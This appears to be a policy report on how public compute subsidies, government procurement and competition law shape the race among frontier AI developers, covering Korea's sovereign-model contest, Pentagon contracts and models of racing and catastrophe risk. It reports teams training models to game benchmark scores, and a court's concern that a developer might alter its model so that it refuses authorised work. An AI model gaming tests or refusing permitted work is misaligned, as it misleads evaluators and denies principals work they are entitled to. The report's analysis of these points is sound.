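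The first round, in January 2026, eliminated two teams. DigitalToday reports that NC AI left because of a low benchmark score. Naver Cloud's scores were high enough, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. Teams had to train their models from scratch, without using weights that someone else had trained. The ministry wanted models that Korea could control in any situation, which is a reasonable security aim. But the rule also directs public compute to the most expensive part of frontier development, even if an adapted open model would serve a hospital or a factory just as well.

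Motif Technologies, a start-up, filled a vacant place in February, and the four remaining teams submitted new models for a second round in August. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a global ranking that combines nine tests, was the largest single item, worth 25 points. The scores below come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, and the index results from 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*.

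| Team | Global index | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated even though the ministry said its model was the best from outside the US and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but the ministry dismissed the objection in September. The three remaining teams are now in a third round, which will leave two finalists in February 2027.

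The contest's safety criterion carries little weight. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists safety as one of seven areas in a domestic benchmark worth 15 points. If the areas count equally, safety is worth about 2 points out of 100. The published scores imply that all four teams got between 12.7 and 13.4 on this benchmark. Motif finished 3.2 points behind the lowest-scoring team to advance, so even a perfect safety result would not have kept it in the contest. In the first round, the ministry and the country's AI Safety Institute assessed safety together as part of a benchmark worth 10 points.

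### How the rules affect what teams do

If the ministry had used only benchmarks in the second round, it would have kept Motif and eliminated LG. LG had the highest benchmark score in the first round, seven months earlier, and the lowest in the second. Both the tests and the models had changed between rounds, but a reversal this large suggests that a ranking on one set of tests is an unreliable basis for awarding public compute.

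Teams can also train their models for the test. AfterQuery, an American data company, approached contestants around July with data and methods that could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. People in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and cannot tell from them how the team trained it. None of the nine tests in the index is specifically about safety, so a team that spends its last month on safety instead of the index gives up points and gets very little in return.

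Giving more weight to users and experts makes a contest harder to game, but it does not necessarily make the models safer. Academics quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) suggested that the third round use several benchmarks and measure usability by response times and running costs. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun, warned that if a global index decides the outcome, the national budget will end up serving a foreign leaderboard. These proposals are sensible, but none would give more weight to preventing harm.

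Each team had about six months to develop its model in the second round, and the third round lasts about five, so a month of safety testing before submission takes up a fifth of the third round. Under a fixed deadline, teams are rewarded for what they can show on the day, not for finishing early. The government could set the same training deadline for every team and then add a separate period for safety tests, so that teams could test carefully without submitting a weaker model.

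Eliminated teams lose access to expensive chips, which adds to the pressure. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) quotes an official who valued the chips for each surviving team at about 40 billion won, or $30 million, for six months. Reports differ on whether the teams get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips each or have to share them. The price suggests 1,000 each, which works out at about $7 per chip-hour, compared with $20 if they share. Motif, which has been eliminated, gets no special support. Several of the academics want the government to help eliminated teams continue their work, which would also make losing less damaging and give teams less reason to cut corners.

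For now, this pressure is mostly confined to Korea. Anthropic spent about $30 million on compute and infrastructure every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. A Korean team that trains its model a month sooner is unlikely to make Anthropic or OpenAI hurry.

### From a national contest to the frontier

A much larger programme could change this. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won to develop a frontier model, more than 20 times the contest's initial budget. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the government's money. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models.

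The decision followed the American developer Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* (이, 2026), vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said that the ministry then began to reconsider the contest. Companies and experts agreed that the competition had changed, and the ministry concluded that the existing programme was too small. Ryu described the contest as a game with a moving target. A target of 95 percent of the best model's performance makes this kind of response likely, because every advance by the leaders leaves the followers further from the goal and gives them a reason to ask for more support.

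Even so, the new programme may not bring Korea level with the leaders. If each new chip does the work of ten H100s, 10,000 of them would equal about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government should state its goal, because next year's frontier will differ from today's. Another academic, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, questioned the need for two programmes, because companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model if it succeeded.

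The government could address both by separating the programmes by use. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has argued that many industries need cheap, secure and specialised models more than the largest ones. Public compute for those models would serve Korean firms without adding a competitor to the frontier race. The frontier programme needs stricter terms because its recipient would be trying to catch up with companies that might speed up in response.

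In October, the ministry had still not decided which companies could take part or how it would structure the investment, though it hoped to choose recipients as early as February 2027. It plans to buy shares as well as lend chips, so the government would profit if its developer pulled ahead. As a shareholder, it could also insist on safety testing before each release, but the delays might reduce the value of its investment.

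## Government purchasing of frontier models

South Korea pays for chips so that companies can build models, while the US government mostly pays for access to models that companies have already built. A subsidy lowers a developer's costs however good its model turns out to be, but a contract goes only to the developers that officials choose, so it can increase the reward for getting ahead. Developers who want a contract will work on whatever the agency's purchasing rules favor, whether that is the newest model, the lowest price or the fewest mistakes on the agency's own work.

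### The 2025 contracts and the one-dollar offers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the full amount depends on the office exercising all its options. Because the four limits were equal, none of these companies could get a larger contract by overtaking the others. But each gained by being one of the four, since developers outside the group got nothing.

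The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, and to brief officials on how they expect AI to develop. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. These exchanges may be worth more to a developer than the money, because they show what the military will want to buy next.

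Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1, to Gemini for 47 cents per agency and to Grok for 42 cents. The developers are subsidising the government, presumably in the hope that officials will get used to their products and later pay full price. A small developer may be unable to make the same offer, and agencies cannot use price to choose between bids of a dollar or less.

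The White House's budget office set general rules for civilian purchases in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025. The memorandum told agencies to encourage competition, avoid depending on one supplier and bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, added that language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither memorandum gives preference to newer models.

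### The 30-day rule

The military's rules favour new models. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". He did not say how much weight the criterion carries or whether a developer that misses the deadline can still win a contract.

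The rule itself rewards fast delivery after a release, not an early release, so a developer that published one model every two years could satisfy it. But under it, a better model replaces an older one within weeks, so a developer that gets ahead can turn its lead into sales sooner. The government has to do any testing within those weeks or start before the release.

Hegseth also required modular systems, in which the military can replace one company's model with another's. This makes it easier for a later developer to win business from an earlier one, which reduces the value of a temporary lead. That weakens the incentive to race, but most of the strategy favours speed. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, objects that this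 turns oversight into a negotiable exception.

Hegseth writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. He may mean AI that behaves as intended, in which case the department is putting speed ahead of safety, or he may mean agreement among the department's own offices. The second reading is plausible because the passage is about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools.

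Deliveries have taken much longer than 30 days. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. In June the company expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Even then, users had to wait for OpenAI's newest model, which a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop would come "soon".

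A first installation takes longer than an update, so the speed of later updates will test the rule more fairly. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret cloud, which is a harder job. It is unclear whether delivery speed has decided any award, because the Pentagon has redacted much of the later contract paperwork.

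The delays gave Google's Gemini a head start of more than eight months over ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Gemini had been there since the platform opened in December 2025. Google gained that time by getting through the approval process first, whether or not it had the best model.

Military users may need better ways to use AI models more than they need newer models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. Allowing both would probably improve the Defense Department's work more than receiving each new model a few weeks earlier, and would do less to encourage a race.

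### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The January strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had been negotiating to extend its 2025 contract to classified networks and wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused those terms. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

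Competitors took over the work quickly. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". By May seven companies had signed, including Google, xAI and the start-up Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes every month.

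Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised national-security work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings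 that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. OpenAI says its own signed Pentagon contract forbids the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. It also says it rejected a draft clause calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) counters that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can keep some limits and still win the work, or whether OpenAI got the contract by giving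 up the limits that Anthropic insisted on.

These limits cover how customers use a model, not how fast a company develops the next one. A developer could accept every military use and still spend heavily on safety research. But the appeals court's reasoning could make developers more cautious about restricting a model after selling it, even for safety reasons, because officials might struggle to tell a safety restriction from a refusal to serve.

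### How much money is at stake

The contracts are tiny compared with the developers' other sales. The table spreads the 2025 ceilings over two years, the length of OpenAI's contract, and uses the revenue estimates for August 2026. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Government spending | Per year | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract, at its ceiling | $100 million | About 0.25% of OpenAI's annualised revenue |
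| Anthropic's 2025 contract, at its ceiling | $100 million | About 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue |
| Two million military users at $20 a month each | $480 million | About 0.5% of the two companies' combined revenue |
| One percent of a $1 trillion defence budget | $10 billion | About 10% of the two companies' combined revenue |

GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, has already passed two million users, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). But office subscriptions for the entire military would hardly change the incentive to race. Much larger purchases could, if the money went mainly to whichever developer was ahead.

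Losing the Pentagon's business has not visibly held Anthropic back. Its annualised revenue overtook OpenAI's by the end of July, five months after Trump's order. The designation could still be expensive if it drives away private customers. If defence contractors and other nervous buyers accounted for 5 percent of Anthropic's sales and all of them left, the company would lose about $3.3 billion a year, more than 30 times what its contract could have paid. A rival estimating what restraint would cost should therefore focus more on its commercial customers than on the contract.

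### Evidence that public money draws in private work

Government purchases can lead companies to develop more products for other customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software to the police. Some police agencies had far more surveillance cameras than others, so their contracts gave suppliers more video for training software. The economists compared companies' output before and after they won a contract, and found that contracts that came with a lot of data led companies to develop substantially more commercial software than contracts that came with little.

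*AI-tocracy* (2023), a related study by the three economists and Andrew Kao, found that facial-recognition companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract. Growing companies may be more likely to win contracts, so the comparison between data-rich and data-poor contracts is better evidence of cause.

American contracts give developers less of this advantage. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government's environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models, and M-25-22 sets a similar default for civilian agencies. Military test data and briefings could still help a developer decide what to build, but this is a much weaker effect than receiving millions of hours of video.

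In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money replaces private research or adds to it. Governments often fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore predicted each industry's public funding from changes in national defence research budgets, which mostly follow military and political events. Across industries in OECD countries, a 10 percent rise in publicly funded research led to about 5 percent more privately funded research. Among French firms, private research also rose with public funding.

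Applying that percentage to frontier AI would be a mistake. It comes from industries where defence money pays for a meaningful part of the research, and it concerns research funding, not purchases of finished products. If the government paid for 1 percent of an industry's research, a 10 percent rise in its funding would equal 0.1 percent of the industry's total, while a 5 percent rise in private research would equal nearly 5 percent. Each extra public dollar would then bring in about $50 of private money, which is implausible.

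Neither line of research shows what happens to safety. Beraja and colleagues counted software products, and Moretti and colleagues measured research spending and productivity. A company that produces more software might test each product less, or it might use the extra income to test more. Facial-recognition companies also do not face the risk of a catastrophe that could end their whole industry, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond to that risk.

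### Can public buyers demand reliability?

Governments can probably buy more carefully than consumers. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks. Someone who tries it on 100 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no serious mistake. An agency that tests it on 5,000 tasks has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Agencies can also test a model on confidential cases and hire specialists to attack it.

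A government's standards can influence purchases well beyond its own. When US agencies encrypt sensitive data, they must use products that an accredited laboratory has tested against a federal standard, and some private buyers look for the same certification. If agencies published similar test results for AI models, a developer might care about them even though federal contracts are a fraction of a percent of its revenue.

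It is less clear that the Pentagon is using this power. Its months of security testing show that it does not accept every product immediately, but a security test may check only whether data stays protected, not whether the model gives correct answers. The 2025 contracts require developers to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The head of the Pentagon's AI office has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham, so the department seems unlikely to reward a developer for taking longer.

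Reliable products also solve only part of the problem. An agency tests the product it is buying, but much of the danger in Gan's model comes from developers training and using more powerful systems internally. A developer could sell the government a reliable product and still race as hard as before to build the next one.

### Scoring one tender

Suppose an agency wants a model to help staff process disability claims. It gives each bid a score from 0 to 100 on four criteria:

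- **Benchmark rank.** The highest-ranked bidder on a public index gets 100, the second 60 and the third 20.
- **Release date.** A bidder that can deliver its newest model within 30 days of release gets 100, and loses 20 for each further month.
- **Tested reliability.** The agency runs 500 past claims through each model five times. The score is the percentage of claims that the model gets right every time.
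- **Price.** The cheapest bid gets 100. A bid that costs 25 percent more gets 80.

Three hypothetical developers bid.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rank | First: 100 | Third: 20 | Second: 60 |
| Delivery after release | 30 days: 100 | Three months: 60 | Four months: 40 |
| Claims right every time | 78% | 82% | 94% |
| Price | $10 million: 80 | $8 million: 100 | $10 million: 80 |

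The agency multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds up the results. The rows below use the same bids with different weights.

| Weight on rank, date, reliability and price | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 91.6 | 56.4 | 66.8 | A |
| 30, 10, 40, 20 | 87.2 | 64.8 | 75.6 | A |
| 10, 0, 70, 20 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 87.8 | C |

Under the first set of weights, Developer A would gain only 3.2 points by making its model as reliable as C's. Developer C would gain 12 points by delivering three months sooner. If C uses those months for testing, the tender gives it a good reason to skip that testing.

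Doubling the weight on reliability does not change the winner. The reliability scores are only 16 points apart, while the scores for rank and date are spread much more widely, so reliability still has little influence on the total. The agency could score mistakes instead. Developer A's model gets 22 percent of claims wrong at least once, and Developer C's only 6 percent. If the model with the fewest mistakes gets 100 points and a model with twice as many gets 50, A's reliability score falls to 27. Developer C then wins under the second set of weights, by 78 points to about 67.

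A minimum standard would be simpler. If the agency required models to get at least 90 percent of the claims right every time, only C would qualify, however the agency weighted the other criteria. The agency would have to keep the claims secret and use new ones for each tender so that bidders couldn't train for the test. Developer A would then have to improve its model's reliability to win the next contract, and releasing a newer model a few weeks earlier would not help.

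## Competition law and the number of competing developers

Competition authorities can change the number of AI developers by blocking mergers or by making a leading company open its systems to newcomers. They also police agreements between rivals, including any promise by several developers to slow down together. Competition law could therefore speed up a race by keeping more developers in it or by deterring them from agreeing to slow down.

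### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

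Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though each firm would expect a net loss from winning. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner expects $60 billion in gains and $80 billion in losses, a net loss of $20 billion. If a rival wins, the firm expects to lose $80 billion. It would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but it is still $60 billion better off winning than losing. In this example the winner breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is one in three, and adding firms raises the chance to that point and beyond.

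When there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms can spend them on safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A tax break on servers could therefore reduce the danger in a concentrated industry and increase it in a crowded one. Jensen and colleagues also found that cheaper compute can help or harm, but in their model the effect depends on how hard it is to make capable AI safe.

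Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This is hard to turn into a rule for authorities, because the critical number of competitors depends on how likely and how damaging a catastrophe would be. Nobody can say with confidence whether today's industry is above or below that number.

### When a new developer brings its own compute

Gan models a different case, in which each new developer brings its own compute and so adds to the industry's total resources. The table shows his baseline results.

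| Developers | Racing hurdle, percent a month | Research share of compute | Months to arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A single developer has no rivals and bears all the danger to the industry, so it behaves as it would under a common rule. With each added rival, the others have one more competitor to take the prize from and bear a smaller share of the danger. A fifth developer has no further effect, because four already put as much compute into research as the model allows.

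These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer races slightly less hard, because the prize becomes a smaller part of a larger industry. But the total danger still rises in every case he calculates, because more developers are creating it. An authority that saw each developer slow down after a new one entered could wrongly conclude that the public was safer.

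The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits a merger better, because the merged company keeps both firms' chips. Gan's model fits the entry of a new developer with new money, unless chips are so scarce that it can only get them by outbidding the others. Under both models, having fewer developers reduces the danger, but this result applies mainly to developers of equal strength. If the second- and third-strongest developers merged, the new company might match the leader. Racing is fiercest between evenly matched rivals, so such a merger could intensify the race even though it leaves fewer developers.

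The benefit of having fewer developers also depends heavily on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 percent, Gan's formula gives hurdles of about 1.1, 1.7 and 2.3 percent a month for two, three and four developers.

### Sharing findings instead of merging

Gan finds that separate developers would stop racing if they all published every capability finding at once. They would have the same knowledge, so working faster would not improve anyone's odds of winning.

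Publication also makes developers take into account the danger they create. Suppose one of three developers does enough extra research to bring its own arrival forward by a month. If it shares its findings, all three arrive only a third of a month sooner. The developer adds as much danger as it would have without sharing, but gains only a third as much time. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 0.25 percent a month, the same as under a common rule.

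In practice, publication would fall short of this. A developer that published three months late would keep a three-month head start. Developers could also keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use the rest.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a smaller step than publishing how to build the next model. It also reduces safety, because a company can monitor and block misuse of a model it runs itself, but not of one that anybody can download and alter (Just Security, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026).

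Some knowledge already spreads without permission. Chinese developers use deceptive methods to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Just Security cites testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation helped cut the lead to four to six months. In Gan's baseline, a 15-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 3.1, and a five-month lead by 1.5. Distillation may therefore make arriving first less valuable, but it also brings more developers close to the frontier. It is unclear which effect is larger.

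### Reviews of partnerships and mergers

Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Competition authorities examined these partnerships in 2024 and 2025, along with Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and left them all in place.

| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
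| Microsoft and Inflection | UK Competition and Markets Authority, September 2024 | A merger, but cleared because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Dropped after member states withdrew their requests for a review |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK Competition and Markets Authority, September 2024 | Outside its powers, because Anthropic's UK business was too small |
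| Google and Anthropic | UK Competition and Markets Authority, November 2024 | Not a merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
| All three partnerships | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), January 2025 | A critical report, but no order to change them |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK Competition and Markets Authority, March 2025 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had influence but not control |

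The FTC's report warned that the partnerships could tie developers to one cloud company and give that company sensitive information about them. The current White House is less concerned. In March 2026 its economic adviser Ryan Baasch said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and welcomed the existence of at least five frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

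Companies can also absorb a rival without buying it, by hiring its leaders and licensing its technology, and this may remove a competitor as completely as a merger does. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would review such deals. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have written to the FTC and the Department of Justice about them, citing Google's hiring of the chief executive and researchers of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools.

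Merger authorities judge whether a deal would harm competition, not whether it would make a race safer, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose one of three equally matched developers owns 20 percent of one rival. When it raises its own odds of winning, half of the increase comes at that rival's expense, and it bears 20 percent of the rival's loss. Its gain from speeding up therefore falls by about a tenth. A competition authority would object to such a stake because it weakens rivalry, but weaker rivalry would also reduce racing. However, the cloud companies' money also pays for compute, so their partnerships may speed up development overall.

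### Duties to share and interoperate

Authorities sometimes require a dominant company to give competitors access to something it controls. In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals, which can include AI companies. A similar rule requiring cloud companies to rent chips to all developers on equal terms would help smaller developers catch up. If the rule led to another frontier developer, the race would become more dangerous according to both models.

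Rules that make it easier to switch between AI models could slow a capability race or speed it up. If customers can move freely, a developer that releases a model six months after its rivals can still win them, so an early lead is worth less. But customers may also leave as soon as a rival has a slightly better model, which would keep every developer under pressure to release new ones.

Mandatory openness can also raise prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that licenses its AI model to a company building an application, before a competing developer enters. The first developer may charge a low fee at the start, because a customer that learns to use its model is less likely to switch later. If regulators require full openness, switching becomes so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the customer and charges a high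 fee before the competitor enters. The customer may then invest less in its application than it would without the rule. This problem can disappear when customers can reuse what they have learned with another model, so regulators might do better to start by making tools and data portable. The paper does not model safety or racing.

### The case against concentration

In a standard textbook model of competition, firms choose how much to sell and the market sets the price. If a service costs $20 to supply and the most any customer would pay is $100, the price would be $36 with four firms, $40 with three and about $47 with two. AI prices do not follow this formula, but customers would probably pay more if a merger left them with only two suppliers.

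A single leading developer could also become politically powerful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the fear that a company with a decisive advantage might turn economic dominance into political control. A government that depended on one developer would find it hard to enforce rules against it. One flaw could also affect every hospital, bank and agency that used the same model. When the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's models quickly, it could do so because competitors had similar products.

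Rivals can also make one another safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead developers to prevent many kinds of accident, since customers prefer products that don't fail. It argues that competition is less likely to prevent catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competitors also have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. A monopolist would have no comparable outsider to test its models.

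These are strong reasons not to approve mergers merely to slow a race. A merger is also hard to undo if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. Where a government can make losing less damaging or apply a common rule to all developers, it can reduce racing and keep several suppliers. The case for helping another developer reach the frontier is much weaker, because most of the benefits of competition for customers can come from companies that run, adapt and resell existing models.

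### What US law lets rivals agree on

Under US antitrust law, some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means courts do not consider justifications for them. The main examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US |
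|---|---|
| A shared method for testing models | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if it doesn't exclude rivals |
| Warnings about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Rule of reason; riskier if companies also exchange prices or product plans |
| A joint delay before releasing models | Possibly an output limit, and so illegal per se |
| A joint limit on research | Uncertain, with similar risks |
| Prices or sales volumes | Illegal per se, with possible prison sentences |

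Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. One antitrust specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

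Developers could reply that slower research does not reduce output. In Gan's model, a common rule would shift compute from research to customers, raising customers' share from 45 percent in a race to about 95 percent. They would have more access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan notes that his model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time pay actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. The act would suit a shared safety laboratory but not a promise to slow down, because it excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project. Just Security adds that the notification route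 rarely fits urgent safety work, which researchers often do without a formal contract.

Companies can also ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but getting one often takes months. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration, and they did not open an inquiry into replacing them until February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

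The law does allow a developer to slow down after seeing others do so, as long as they have not agreed on it. Fudenberg and Koh find that two evenly matched firms can both pause in this way while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but that both race once it is far beyond that point. Restraint without an agreement is therefore least likely to last when AI is furthest ahead of safety research and the public most needs developers to slow down.

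### What EU law lets rivals agree on

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". A joint cap on AI research would likely fall under this prohibition. Companies can still defend such an agreement if they prove that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition.

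Whether competition law permits an agreement between competitors depends heavily on its purpose, as two European cases show. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines, because the benefits of lower electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.) An AI agreement that raised a minimum safety standard would be more like the washing machine agreement, unless it also stopped developers from exceeding that standard, as the carmakers' agreement did.

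Safety standards are easier to defend under EU competition law when any developer can help write them and can use them on fair terms. Developers therefore have much more freedom to agree on safety tests than on release dates.

### The White House accord and the proposed exemption

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, promising to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing on a test is unlikely to be a problem, but the companies would face more legal risk if they discussed release dates or adopted standards too expensive for smaller developers to meet. The President's signature does not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that informal government approval is no defence.

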